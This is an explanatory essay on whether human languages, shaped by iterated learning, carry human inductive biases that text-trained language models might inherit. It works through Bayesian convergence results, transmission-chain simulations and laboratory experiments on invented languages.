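# Language as a culturally evolved store of human inductive biases

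## Inductive bias, iterated learning and the argument from text

Human languages survive because children learn them from the speech or signing around them, then produce the speech or signing that younger people learn from. Researchers in cultural evolution, the study of how learned behaviour changes as it passes between people, hold that this cycle has shaped languages to suit the minds that learn them. If so, a language contains traces of how humans group things and generalise from a few cases. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn mostly from human-written text, so they might come to organise concepts as people do, although they have no human biology. This argument has several steps, and any of them could be wrong even if the others are right.

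### Two rules that fit one example

Suppose someone points at a blue triangle and calls it a "blick". A learner who favours shape will conclude that the word means "triangle", while one who favours colour will conclude that it means "blue thing". McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, use this example to introduce inductive bias, which is whatever leads a learner to prefer one generalisation over another when both fit the data.

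Every learner needs such a bias, because any finite set of examples fits more than one rule. In a psychology task called the number game, people see a few members of a hidden set of numbers and judge which other numbers belong. Ellis (2023) points out in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* that the number 16 alone could come from the squares, the even numbers, or an arbitrary set containing only 16 and 97. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, people are nearly certain that other powers of two belong, but they still give 24 some chance and almost rule out 23.

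Grammar poses the same problem. An English speaker turns "The zebra does chuckle" into a question by moving "does" to the front. The rule could be to move the first auxiliary verb in the sentence, or to move the one that goes with the main verb. Short sentences fit both rules. The rules give different results only in sentences such as "Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle", where moving the first auxiliary produces nonsense. The linguist Noam Chomsky claimed that children rarely hear such sentences, yet all settle on the main-verb rule. He concluded that they must have an innate bias toward rules based on sentence structure, and linguists have argued about that conclusion ever since.

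An inductive bias need not be innate, though. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on Bayesian models lists innate constraints, knowledge from other experiences and a general preference for simplicity as possible sources. "Innate endowment" is therefore narrower than "inductive bias", because it covers only the biases and knowledge that a human has through biology, before learning. The argument from text depends on this distinction, since a network might acquire through experience a preference that humans owe to biology.

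Cognitive scientists often write inductive biases down as probabilities. The *prior* is how strongly a learner believes a hypothesis before seeing any data. The *likelihood* is how probable the data would be if that hypothesis were true, and the *posterior* is how strongly the learner believes the hypothesis afterwards. Bayes' rule connects them, with h for a hypothesis, d for the data, and a sum that runs over every hypothesis h′ under consideration:

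P(h | d) = P(d | h) P(h) / Σ P(d | h′) P(h′)

Suppose a learner hears a blue triangle called a "blick" in a world of nine objects, three shapes in three colours. The learner gives the meaning "triangle" a prior of 0.8 and "blue thing" a prior of 0.2. Each meaning covers three objects, so if speakers pick at random among the objects a word covers, the blue triangle has a likelihood of one third under either meaning. The posterior therefore stays at 0.8 and 0.2. Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2010) write in *Probabilistic models of cognition* that inductive biases are the only basis for choosing between hypotheses that fit equally well. Biases have the most influence when data are scarce. If the speaker also calls a red triangle a blick, the likelihood of "blue thing" drops to zero and the prior no longer matters.

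### Relearning through a bottleneck

Anyone learning a language hears only a small fraction of the sentences it allows. Linguists call this limited sample the bottleneck. It matters because languages are passed on through iterated learning, which *Iterated Learning* (Smith, 2025) describes as learning from people who themselves learned in the same way. Researchers study this process in the laboratory with transmission chains, which work like the children's game of passing on a whispered message. In chains that the psychologist Frederic Bartlett ran as early as 1932, a participant studied a drawing or a story and tried to reproduce it from memory, and the reproduction then went to the next participant. *Iterated learning and the evolution of language* (Kirby, Griffiths and Smith, 2014) describes how the material shifted toward what participants expected, with odd drawings turning into conventional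 ones.

Suppose a language has names for 27 short animations, one for each combination of three shapes, three colours and three movements. Because of the bottleneck, each learner encounters only half of the names. If the names are unrelated, the learner cannot work out the rest and must invent them, so much of the vocabulary changes with each new learner. If each name instead combines one syllable for the colour, one for the shape and one for the movement, nine syllables cover all 27 animations. A learner who has encountered each syllable can then name animations they have never seen, so the language can pass through the bottleneck intact.

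Learners fill gaps in the sample with whatever seems natural to them. If most of them share a preference, their small changes add up over generations. According to Smith, models of this process show chains of learners settling on systems that reflect the learners' priors, and in some restricted cases match them exactly.

People also use language to tell each other things. Smith's earlier review, *How language learning and language use create linguistic structure* (2022), describes an experiment in which participants only had to learn and recall names for pictures. The vocabulary shrank to a handful of words that each covered many pictures, which made it easy to learn but nearly useless for telling the pictures apart. When pairs of participants had to communicate, they kept the distinctions, and names built from meaningful parts gradually appeared. A natural language therefore reflects what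 its speakers needed to express as well as what its learners found easy, and inferring human biases from it requires separating the two.

### Learning by predicting the next word

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that assigns a probability to each word that might come next. In its example, a model given the words "So long and thanks for" assigns "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. During training, the model predicts the next word, compares its prediction with the word that actually follows, and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the error. It repeats this over an enormous amount of text. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights, on more than 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

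Even if no one tells a network what a flower is, it will predict the word after "With roses, dahlias, and peonies, I was surrounded by" more accurately if its weights reflect that all three are flowers. A learner can also infer that "difficult" and "hard" have similar meanings because both are used to describe decisions and steep hills. Linguists have called this idea the distributional hypothesis since the 1950s.

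After this first stage, known as pretraining, developers continue to train a model on instructions paired with good responses, and on people's preferences between answers. Human judgement also shapes the model through this later training, so text prediction is not the only possible cause when a finished chatbot behaves in a human-like way. Models can also learn from examples in a prompt without any change to their weights, which Jurafsky and Martin call in-context learning. Experimenters can therefore pose the blick problem to a model by describing a blue triangle, attaching a new word to it, and asking what else the word covers.

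### The argument in four premises

The argument from text runs as follows.

1. Repeated learning makes languages fit human learners.
2. Languages, and the texts people write in them, therefore carry information about human biases.
3. A network that predicts text well picks up that structure.
4. It thereby comes to organise concepts, and perhaps to generalise, as humans do, without their innate endowment.

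The "therefore" in premise 2 marks an inference from a product to its cause. Languages have words for dogs at least partly because there are dogs, and a widespread grammatical pattern might result more from the needs of conversation than from learners' biases. So text can contain information about human biases that is hard to separate from the effects of everything else that shaped it.

The argument depends even more on the "thereby" in premise 4. A network might reproduce every effect of a human bias on language without having the bias, just as a clerk can faithfully maintain a filing system without sharing the tastes of the person who designed it.

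The phrase "without their innate endowment" also needs care, because a network does not start out blank. *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (2024) argues that modern language models result from two rounds of optimisation, the training of each model and a selection among models that resembles natural selection in a species. It concludes that a model's success or failure is weak evidence about whether humans need innate biases for language. This does not refute premise 4, which requires only that a network lack the human endowment. A network can lack that endowment and still have useful starting biases from another source.

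### Vocabulary as an inheritance

In *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?*, Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2026) ask whether language helps make a mind intelligent in the human way. Researchers in artificial intelligence had long treated language instead as a problem that a sufficiently intelligent machine would eventually solve.

Their case rests largely on vocabulary. Lupyan and colleagues regard vocabularies as products of collective intelligence, rather than as labels for categories that nature had already marked out. Very few people, if any, could invent a set of words for exact quantities, for example, yet children learn one without much trouble along with the rest of their language. Adults without number words struggle to represent exact quantities even when they live in a society that counts. On this view, every language holds thousands of such "prediscovered abstractions",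 which are far easier to learn than to reinvent and are "the iterated output of collective minds". A network that has to predict recipes, confessions of feeling and scientific findings will do best if it models whatever produced them. Lupyan and colleagues think it ends up with a compressed model of the world as humans see it.

Number words don't fit premise 1 well. If hardly anyone would invent them unaided, they can't simply reflect what learners were already inclined to think. They persist because they are useful and because people can learn them once someone has invented them. Text can therefore pass on cultural achievements that no single person's biases would have produced. This supports the idea that a network can acquire human concepts from text, but it leaves open how the network would generalise from something new.

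Much of the supporting evidence concerns people. Deaf children who grow up without a conventional sign language have trouble with spatial reasoning and with theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe. In experiments, people learn a new category more easily when it has a name. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, however, argue that language serves only communication, since the brain areas that respond to sentences don't respond during arithmetic and other nonverbal tasks. Lupyan and colleagues reply that a skill language helped to build can later run separately in the adult brain. They point to adults who lose language after a stroke and show no pronounced deficit in theory of mind. The reply is reasonable, but children without a shared language also miss much ordinary conversation and company, so their difficulties can't be attributed to missing vocabulary alone.

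The direct test would compare networks that learn from language with networks that learn only from other data. Lupyan and colleagues predict that networks without language could match the intelligence of non-human animals but would struggle with analogy, theory of mind and the human ability to learn many kinds of skills unrelated to survival. They do not report such a comparison.

### Content, bias and motive

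Premise 4 conflates two things that a model might learn from text. *Inherited content* is the human categories and relations that a model reproduces because its training text expresses them. *Inherited bias* is a human-like way of generalising from new data, which the model also acquired from its training text. A model that groups triangles with squares and places navy nearer to blue than to orange has human content. Its bias shows only when it learns a new word, such as "blick" for a red square, and extends it to a red triangle or to a blue square. *Culturally transmitted color categories in LLMs reflect a learning bias* (2025) makes the same distinction when it uses invented colour vocabularies to test whether models "simply mimic patterns in their training data".

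What a learner has already learned can become an inductive bias. A learner who has met hundreds of nouns that each name things of a particular shape has good reason to expect the next noun to do the same, and will then generalise by shape. McCoy and Griffiths deliberately produced an effect of this kind in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2023). They wrote down a prior, drew many hypotheses from it, turned each into a small learning task, and trained a network across the tasks. The network took on the prior's biases while keeping the flexibility of a neural network. Data can therefore give a network a bias, at least when someone designs the data to do so. *Using Natural Language and Program Abstractions to Instill Human Inductive Biases* (Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses language itself to convey human biases. Ordinary text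 is a harder case than purpose-built tasks, because nobody designed it to teach a prior.

A model could share human concepts and ways of generalising without sharing human motives. It could have an accurate concept of jealousy, and generalise about jealous people as a human would, without wanting anything that a jealous person wants. The four premises are about what people find easy to learn and how they categorise things, so they do not imply anything about a model's goals.

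Kirby and Smith defend premise 1. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) accepts that human learning biases shape languages but denies that models come to share them. That denial depends on a model's prediction error being a fair measure of how easily it learns. On premise 3, Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, agree with Lupyan that models have learned real linguistic structure, while Bolhuis, Murphy and their colleagues deny that models grasp the principles of grammar. Futrell and Mahowald do not go as far as the strongest reading of premise 4. They think that some of the models' biases match the structure of language, and that a model can be informative about language without sharing every human bias.

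## When repeated learning reproduces the learners' prior

Premise 2, that languages and texts carry information about human biases, would be well supported if repeated learning produced languages that matched what learners were inclined to expect. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, proved that this happens under certain conditions. The proof takes only a few lines, but its conditions need more attention because real language learning does not meet several of them.

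### The convergence theorem

The model is a transmission chain in which each learner hears some utterances d and settles on a language h. All learners start with the same prior P(h) and use Bayes' rule to calculate the posterior P(h | d). The theorem applies to samplers, learners who then pick a language at random in proportion to its posterior probability. If the posterior is 70% for one language and 30% for another, about seven in ten samplers will adopt the first. Maximisers always pick the most probable language, so all of them will adopt the first.

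Each learner hears only the previous one, so the next learner's language depends on the current learner's language and on nothing earlier. Mathematicians call such a sequence a Markov chain. The probability of moving from language h′ to language h is

P(next is h | current is h′) = Σ P(h | d) P(d | h′)

where the sum runs over every set of utterances d that the current learner might produce.

Now suppose that the current learner speaks each language with exactly its prior probability. The next learner's probabilities follow in four steps.

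1. The current learner produces the utterances d with probability Σ P(d | h′) P(h′), summed over all languages. This is the denominator of Bayes' rule, or P(d) for short.
2. A sampler who hears d picks h with probability P(h | d) = P(d | h) P(h) / P(d).
3. Multiplying these two probabilities cancels P(d) and leaves P(d | h) P(h).
4. Summing over every possible d leaves P(h), because a speaker of h must produce something and the probabilities P(d | h) therefore add up to 1.

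So the next learner also speaks each language with its prior probability, and so does every learner after that. A distribution that reproduces itself this way is called stationary. The chain approaches this distribution from any starting point if the chain is ergodic, meaning that every language can eventually lead to every other and the chain doesn't go round in a fixed cycle.

Intuitively, the utterances that start a chain influence it only once, while the prior influences every learner. Griffiths and Kalish also recognised the process as a form of Gibbs sampling, a method statisticians use to explore complicated probability distributions by drawing one variable at a time. Here successive learners draw the variables, which are a language and a set of utterances.

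The theorem predicts how often each language will appear, but not which one a given learner will speak. If the prior is 60% for language A and 40% for language B, a single chain keeps switching between the two and spends 60% of its time in A. Among many separate chains, 60% will be in A at any point after many generations, and this is the proportion that matters for comparing the world's languages.

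The size of the bottleneck does not affect these proportions. Learners who hear more utterances copy their teachers more faithfully, so the chain takes longer to reach the prior, but it still reaches it. This was surprising because in earlier simulations the bottleneck was the main reason languages became regular.

The result depends on the following assumptions.

- All learners share the same prior and consider the same set of languages.
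- Each learner hears one teacher. The result also holds in a very large population if each learner hears one randomly chosen member.
- Learners know how speakers of each language produce utterances, including how often they make errors.
- Learners sample from the posterior.
- The chain is ergodic and has run for long enough.
- No language gives its speakers an advantage in passing it on, for example by making communication easier.
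- A language carries no expectations about which things there are to talk about.

As with other inductive biases, the prior need not be innate, and Griffiths and Kalish count knowledge from outside language as part of it.

### Two languages and one utterance

A special case of one of their examples shows how much depends on the choice between sampling and maximising. Language A has a prior of 0.6 and language B a prior of 0.4. Each learner hears a single utterance, which is either "a" or "b". Speakers of A say "a" 90% of the time, and speakers of B say it 10% of the time. The posterior probability of A is then

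after "a": (0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1) = 0.54 / 0.58 ≈ 0.93

after "b": (0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.06 / 0.42 ≈ 0.14

A sampler taught by a speaker of A adopts A with probability 0.9 × 0.93 + 0.1 × 0.14, or about 0.85. A sampler taught by a speaker of B adopts A with probability 0.1 × 0.93 + 0.9 × 0.14, or about 0.22. If 60% of one generation speak A, the share in the next is 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.22, which is again 60%. In a chain that starts with a speaker of B, the first learner has a 22% chance of adopting A, the fifth has a 54% chance and the tenth has a 59% chance.

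Maximisers, by contrast, adopt whichever language fits what they heard, because the posterior favours A after "a" and B after "b". One in ten learners switches from A to B, and one in ten from B to A. The chain therefore settles at 50% for each language, and the prior has no effect.

If the utterances are less informative, so that speakers of A say "a" 55% of the time and speakers of B say it 45% of the time, the posterior probability of A is about 0.65 after "a" (0.33 / 0.51) and about 0.55 after "b" (0.27 / 0.49). The share of samplers who speak A still settles at 60%. Maximisers now choose A whatever they hear, so every learner after the first speaks it.

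| Long-run share of language A (prior 60%) | Speakers of A say "a" 90% of the time | Speakers of A say "a" 55% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Samplers | 60% | 60% |
| Maximisers | 50% | 100% |

The maximisers in the middle and last columns have the same mild preference, but someone who saw only their languages would probably conclude that the first group had no bias and the second had an absolute one. Different biases can also produce the same result. In the middle column, maximisers settle at 50% whether their prior for A is 51% or 89%. The strength of a bias therefore can't be inferred from languages without also knowing how learners choose and how informative their evidence is.

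The calculation also shows that convergence can be slow. If speakers use the wrong form only once in a thousand utterances, a chain of samplers needs more than 160 generations, or over four thousand years at 25 years per generation, to halve the gap between its current state and the prior. Features that people transmit very reliably may therefore still reflect the language's history more than the learners' prior.

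### How weak preferences become strong universals

Real languages share many features, so much of what a child hears doesn't help the child choose between two candidates. Suppose half of all utterances fit A and B equally well, and the other half have the 10% error rate of the first example. A maximiser who hears an uninformative utterance relies on the prior and picks A every time. The long-run share of A then rises to 92% for any prior on A between 50% and 90%, so a very slight preference can make a language nearly universal.

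Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths, in *Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language*, a conference paper of 2006, applied this idea to regularity. Their languages assign each of four meanings to one of four classes, much as English verbs fall into groups according to how they form the past tense. A fully regular language puts all four meanings in the same class. The learners were maximisers whose prior made any one fully regular language only 1.7 times as probable as any one fully irregular language, and speakers made errors 5% of the time. Multiplying the published figure for a single language by the number of languages of each type gives these shares:

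| Type of language | Number of languages | Share of prior | Learners hear ten examples | Learners hear six | Learners hear three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four meanings in one class | 4 | 2.3% | 58% | 70% | 84% |
| Three in one class, one in another | 48 | 21% | 36% | 27% | 16% |
| Two in one class, two in another | 36 | 15% | 1.6% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Two in one class, the others separate | 144 | 53% | 4.7% | 2.3% | 0.5% |
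| All four in different classes | 24 | 8% | 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0% |

Fully regular languages make up 2.3% of the prior but 84% of the outcome when each learner hears three examples. A learner that always picks the most probable language, and has even a slight preference for regularity, fills the gaps in its examples with regular forms every time. With ten examples there are fewer gaps, so the effect is weaker.

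Some bias is still necessary. When Dowman and colleagues made all languages equally probable in the prior, no type of language gained a clear advantage. When they made some meanings more frequent than others, the frequent ones were more often irregular, because learners heard them often enough to pick up the exceptions. The ten most common English verbs are likewise all irregular in the past tense.

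Griffiths and Kalish found a similar contrast with compositional languages, in which each part of a signal stands for part of the meaning. Their simulation had four such languages and 256 arbitrary ones, and the prior gave each group half the total probability. Samplers spoke compositional languages about half the time, however many utterances they heard. Maximisers who heard only one utterance always spoke compositional languages.

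Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths drew a biological conclusion from this effect in *Innateness and culture in the evolution of language* (2007). If a weak innate bias and a strong one lead to the same languages, people with the strong one gain no advantage from it. Natural selection then does not maintain the strength of the bias, and the genes behind it can drift. *Simplicity and Specificity in Language* (2016) even suggests that the strength of a learning constraint may be unrelated to how strongly it shows up across languages.

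This partly helps the argument from text. If a pattern found in every language does not prove a powerful innate constraint, a network may have less innate human bias to make up for than Chomsky's argument implies. But amplification can also make text exaggerate human preferences. A network that took the regularity of the simulated languages as its prior would favour regularity far more than the learners who produced those languages.

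So it matters whether people are closer to samplers or maximisers. Griffiths and Kalish point out that people in many learning experiments match probabilities. If an answer is right 70% of the time, they give it about 70% of the time, although they would score higher by always giving it. Smith (2011), in *Learning bias, cultural evolution of language, and the biological evolution of the language faculty*, reports that sampling models have fitted human data well in several studies of learning and transmission. Smith also describes a reason why evolution might favour maximising, though this isn't evidence that people actually do it. People who need to understand each other do better if they draw the same conclusion from the same evidence. Two maximisers who hear "a" in the first version of the two-language example always agree, while two samplers agree only 87% of the time.

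### Several teachers

Besides assuming that people are samplers, the theorem assumes that each of them learns from one person. Smith (2009), in *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents*, changed only the second assumption. The population was infinitely large, the priors were again 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, speakers made errors 5% of the time, and each learner heard three utterances. When all three came from the same teacher, the population settled at 60% A, as the theorem predicts. When each came from a randomly chosen speaker, a population that began evenly divided ended at 98% A. If the population began with less than about 45% A, B took over, even though every learner's prior favoured A.

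This happens because the learners assume that everything they hear comes from one language. Suppose a learner hears "b" twice and "a" once. If 5% of utterances are errors, that evidence is 19 times as probable under B as under A. A two-to-one majority therefore raises the posterior for B to about 93%, even though the prior favours A. Whichever language has more speakers gains more in each generation.

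The strength of the prior again hardly matters. Evenly divided populations with a prior of 51% for A ended at 98% A, and those with a prior of 90% ended at 99%. When learners heard more utterances, A dominated more completely, whereas among maximisers more utterances weaken amplification. In a larger version with 27 languages, some languages with a high or middling prior became rarer than languages with the lowest prior, so ranking learners' preferences by counting speakers would have given the wrong order.

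Ferdinand and Zuidema (2009), in *Thomas' theorem meets Bayes' rule*, found that with just two samplers per generation, the distribution of languages no longer matched the prior. In their model, the next generation heard the pooled utterances of both samplers. If one speaks A and the other speaks B, the pooled utterances follow probabilities that belong to neither language, so learners who consider only A and B have no correct hypothesis. The distribution still approximately matches the prior when the prior is nearly flat and the languages are hard to tell apart.

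The population can still converge to the prior if learners allow for the mixture. Smith's 2011 review describes a model by Burkett and Griffiths in which learners may infer several languages instead of one. The more readily they do so, the closer the population comes to the prior. Bilingual children can learn two languages from different speakers, but when speakers of the same language differ slightly, children may well look for a single rule.

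Ferdinand and Zuidema also question whether the prior captures all of a learner's bias. In one of their single-teacher chains, maximisers had priors of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for three languages. The languages ended up equally common when each learner heard one item, but their shares were about 83%, 15% and 3% when each heard two. The result also depends on how sharply learners expect the languages to differ, and Ferdinand and Zuidema argue that this expectation is part of a learner's bias too.

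### Learners with different priors

*When Extremists Win* (Navarro, Perfors and colleagues, 2018) points out that a chain reveals its learners' priors when they all share the same ones, which is often an unreasonable assumption. The two-language example shows how people with extreme views can have disproportionate influence.

Suppose a coin toss decides which of two kinds of learner comes next in a chain of samplers. One kind mildly prefers B, with a prior of 0.4 for A, and the other is almost certain of A, with a prior of 0.99. As before, speakers use their own language's usual form 90% of the time. The average prior for A is just under 70%, but the chain spends 82% of its time in A. This is because learners with the mild prior mostly pass on what they heard, while those with the extreme prior adopt A 92% of the time even after hearing "b".

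The outcome also depends on how the population is organised. Ferdinand and Zuidema gave every generation the same mixture of samplers with different priors, and each generation learned from the pooled output of the one before. The result was the average of what each kind of sampler would have produced in a population of its own. In other arrangements, such as the coin-toss chain, a common pattern could reflect the strong preference of some learners more than the typical preference of the whole group.

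### Networks in place of Bayesian learners

Weak preferences can have strong effects even if nobody calculates a posterior. Smith's review describes a model by Boyd and Richerson in which each learner has two teachers. If the teachers agree, the learner copies them. If they disagree, the learner picks A with probability (1 + B) / 2, where B measures the strength of the bias. When a share p of the population speaks A, the share in the next generation is

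p + B p (1 − p)

Any bias toward A, however small, eventually leads the whole population to use A. When the bias B is 0.1, a learner whose teachers disagree picks A 55% of the time, and A grows from 1% to 99% of speakers in about ninety generations.

In *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026) replaced the Bayesian learners with simple neural networks. Each network learned to produce signals for objects with features such as shape, colour and movement. Part of each signal described the object's features, and another part was an arbitrary name unique to that object. Training stopped before the network had learned everything, and its outputs became the training data for the next network.

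A network with one layer of weights learns all the patterns in a language at the same time, so every generation loses some of each. If each generation recovers 90% of a pattern's strength, about 35% is left after ten generations and 0.5% after fifty. Eventually the language disappears, leaving only the small random weights that each network started with. Jarvis and colleagues compare this to a Bayesian chain returning to its prior, with the starting weights as the prior.

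Adding a second layer makes the network learn the strongest patterns first, each in a sudden burst, with little progress on weaker ones until later. If training stops at the right moment, the strong patterns pass intact to the next generation and the weak ones become weaker. Weaker patterns take longer to learn, so they fall further behind with each generation. In all the languages Jarvis and colleagues analysed, the strongest pattern linked features to their descriptions. A chain can therefore lose some of the arbitrary naming while keeping all the compositional structure. In a simulation with eight objects, ten generations removed the weakest patterns and left the others unchanged.

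These networks' preference for compositional languages comes from the order in which they learn, not from a built-in prior. They can preserve structure from the first language but can't add structure it lacks, so what survives depends on that language and on when the modellers stop the training. A chain of two-layer networks can preserve part of its first language indefinitely, whereas a chain of Bayesian samplers would eventually lose all trace of it. Each network also trains on every object, so limited training time takes the place of the usual bottleneck. If human learning has anything in common with these networks, some widespread features of language could be old patterns that happened to be easy to keep.

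### A world with its own categories

Griffiths and Kalish assume that seeing objects, without hearing any words for them, gives a learner no information about the language. Perfors and Navarro drop that assumption in *Language evolution is shaped by the structure of the world* (2011). For example, a learner who sees that the local animals are either very large or very small might expect separate words for the two groups before hearing either word.

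Let x stand for the objects that a learner encounters, and Q(x) for the probability that the world supplies them. The learner first updates the prior P(h) to P(h | x) on seeing the objects, and then updates it again on hearing their names. For any particular set of objects, the cancellation in the convergence proof works as before, with P(h | x) in place of P(h). If each learner sees a representative sample of the world, the chain settles at approximately

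π(h) = Σ P(h | x) Q(x)

where π(h) is the long-run probability of language h and the sum runs over the possible sets of objects. This is the prior after learners have adjusted it to the world they live in. If the objects tell learners nothing about the language, P(h | x) equals P(h) and the original theorem returns.

For example, suppose learners have a prior of 0.7 for a language that sorts things by size and 0.3 for one that sorts them by colour, and the objects they typically see are four times as probable under the colour language. The chain then settles at about (0.3 × 4) / (0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 1), or 63%, for colour, even though the prior favours size.

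Perfors and Navarro tested the idea with 36 squares in six sizes and six shades from black to white. In the control condition, sizes and shades were evenly spaced. In the size condition, a gap separated three small sizes from three large ones, and in the colour condition, a similar gap separated three dark shades from three light ones. Each chain began with 36 random three-letter words. Participants studied the names of half the squares and then named all 36, and their answers became the language for the next person. Each condition had two chains of 20 people.

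The final vocabularies divided the squares along the gaps. Perfors and Navarro measured this with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 when two groupings are identical and averages 0 when they match only by chance. Vocabularies in the size condition scored 0.70 against a division into small and large squares, and 0.08 against a division into dark and light. In the colour condition, the scores were 0.70 for dark and light and 0.07 for small and large. Vocabularies in the control condition matched neither division better than chance.

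Two chains per condition is a small sample, and Perfors and Navarro call the scores somewhat preliminary. It is also unclear how the gaps had their effect. Participants may have expected the words to follow the gaps, as the formula assumes, or they may have confused similar-looking squares and mixed up their names. Either way, a vocabulary that separates dark things from light ones could come from people who care about brightness, or from a world where most things are clearly dark or clearly light.

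### What premise 2 can still claim

Real children hear many speakers, who may not share a prior and who talk about a world with its own structure. How common a pattern is across languages is therefore a poor measure of how strongly people prefer it. This rules out the strongest version of premise 2, in which a network could recover the human prior from the frequency of patterns alone.

It is still reasonable to make the weaker claim that languages can indicate the direction of a learning bias, even when they don't reflect its strength. Patterns that recur in unrelated languages need some explanation, and learners' preferences are a plausible one. In most of the models where each learner has one teacher, the most common languages are also the ones learners prefer. In the populations where learners have several teachers, though, the direction can be misleading too.

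Text-trained models face a further difficulty, because the theorem describes proportions across many languages, or within one chain over a very long time, while a network trained mainly on English learns from a single outcome. If learners preferred A to B by 60 to 40 and English happened to have B, nothing in English text would show that people lean towards A. A preference that separately affected many of English's thousands of words and constructions would still leave a visible trend, but a preference about a single general feature, such as whether verbs usually come before their objects, would be much harder to detect. Text in many languages helps, although related languages inherit features from a common ancestor and so don't count as independent outcomes.

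To separate learners' preferences from the other influences on a language, researchers need to control what people hear and what they talk about. They can do this with invented languages.

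## Evidence that human languages have been shaped by their learners

A chain of learners is most informative when someone has measured the learners' bias beforehand. Psychologists had measured it for a wordless task in which people learn to predict the height of one bar on a screen from the length of another. People tend to guess at first that a longer bar means a taller one, and they need the least training when that rule is correct. To test whether chains would move towards this rule, experimenters arranged 288 students at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette into 32 chains of nine. Each student studied 50 pairs of bars and then predicted heights for 50 lengths, half of them new. The next student learned from those predictions.

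Eight chains began with the expected rule, that longer means taller. The other 24 began with the reverse rule, a U-shaped curve or random pairs. Of these, 20 ended with the expected rule, three settled on the reverse rule, and one had not settled after nine students. People therefore moved towards a known bias, much as the convergence theorem predicts, but 32 chains are too few to check whether the final rules matched the exact proportions of a prior.

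### Languages that nobody designed

Kirby, Cornish and Smith (2008), in *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory*, used the same method with invented languages. The first person in each chain learned random names for animations of coloured, moving shapes. Each participant then named all the animations, and the next person learned from a sample of those names. In the first version of the experiment, participants only had to learn and recall the names, and the vocabulary shrank. Smith (2018) reports in *How Culture and Biology Interact to Shape Language and the Language Faculty* that words first came to cover related groups, such as squares of every colour, and that many chains ended with no distinctions left.

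In the second version, the experimenters removed ambiguous names before passing a language on. By the tenth participant, one chain had arrived at these names, which Kirby and colleagues reproduce in their 2014 review:

| | Bouncing | Looping |
|---|---|---|
| Black circle | nehoplo | nehopilu |
| Black triangle | nekiplo | nekipilu |
| Blue circle | lahoplo | lahopilu |
| Blue triangle | lakiplo | lakipilu |

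The beginning of each name gives the colour, the middle gives the shape and the ending gives the movement. None of the participants meant to invent such a system.

Removing ambiguous names is an artificial substitute for conversation, so in *Compression and communication in the cultural evolution of linguistic structure*, Kirby, Tamariz and colleagues (2015) had pairs of participants learn a language and use it to tell each other which picture they meant. The next pair then learned the names they had used. These languages became compositional. When the same pair kept communicating and no newcomers had to learn the language, the names mostly stayed unrelated to one another.

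If a language names 27 animations by combining nine meaningful syllables, newcomers can learn the syllables instead of memorising 27 unrelated names. Two people who already know 27 unrelated names, however, would gain little by switching to such a language. Compositional names therefore reflect learners' preference for simplicity, but only because the need to communicate rules out an even simpler language that uses one word for everything.

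Smith reports that a later replication with greater statistical power also produced compositional languages. In simulations, however, pairs developed compositional names even without newcomers if they had seen little of the language before they began to communicate, or if only their last few exchanges influenced their choices. People keep learning while they talk, which makes it hard to separate the effects of learning from those of use, even in a laboratory.

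### Biases from outside language

Participants in these experiments already spoke a language built from reusable parts and may have expected the invented one to work the same way. Cornish, Dale and colleagues (2017), in *Sequence Memory Constraints Give Rise to Language-Like Structure through Iterated Learning*, reduced this problem by using a memory test without meanings or communication. *The language faculty that wasn't* describes chains of ten people, each of whom studied 15 strings of consonants and tried to recall them all. Before passing the recalled strings to the next person, the experimenters swapped the letters systematically, for example replacing every X with a T, so that keyboard positions and familiar abbreviations could not help. The strings still developed statistical patterns like those of language, which Cornish and colleagues attribute to the way people remember sequences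 in chunks.

Animals have no language to bring to the task. Smith describes chains of baboons whose reproductions of visual patterns became more systematic. According to Kirby and colleagues' review, an abnormal zebra finch song quickly returned to normal in chains where young birds learned it from older ones. At least some of the structure that emerges in human chains could therefore come from general habits of memory and perception that people share with other species.

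### Why one of two names disappears

Natural languages rarely leave the choice between two forms entirely to chance. *The evolution of frequency distributions* (Reali and Griffiths, 2009) reports three experiments in which people made inconsistent links between words and meanings more regular. This bias toward regularity can be too weak to notice in a single learner, but its effects build up along a chain in which each person learns from the one before.

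This can happen even among people who seem to have no bias. Suppose a learner hears an object called by each of two names five times. They then name it ten times, choosing each name with a probability equal to its share of what they heard. By chance they may produce a split of six to four, and the next learner starts from there. A name that disappears never comes back. On average the variation, measured as the product of the two names' shares, falls by a tenth with each learner, so about 35% of it is left after ten learners.

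Learners who copy frequencies in this way behave as if they expect languages to be consistent. A Bayesian learner who considered every ratio of the two names equally likely, and who heard the same name ten times out of ten, would still use the other name about one time in twelve. A learner who copies frequencies would never use it again. So although chance determines which name survives, the loss of variation reflects an expectation that learners share.

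### Words for quantities

Researchers can't rerun the history of natural languages, but they can compare meanings that languages express in a single word with meanings that no language seems to express that way. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik, 2026) reviews work of this kind. One of its main examples is quantifiers, words such as "many", "few" and "every".

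If many students own a red bicycle, then many students own a bicycle. "Few" reverses the inference, so if few students own a bicycle, then few own a red one. Linguists call a quantifier monotone if it supports either inference. "An even number of" supports neither, since one more bicycle owner can make a true sentence false. Jon Barwise and Robin Cooper proposed in 1981 that all simple quantifiers in every language are monotone or combine monotone conditions, as "exactly three" combines "at least three" with "at most three". Languages can express the other meanings, but only with longer phrases.

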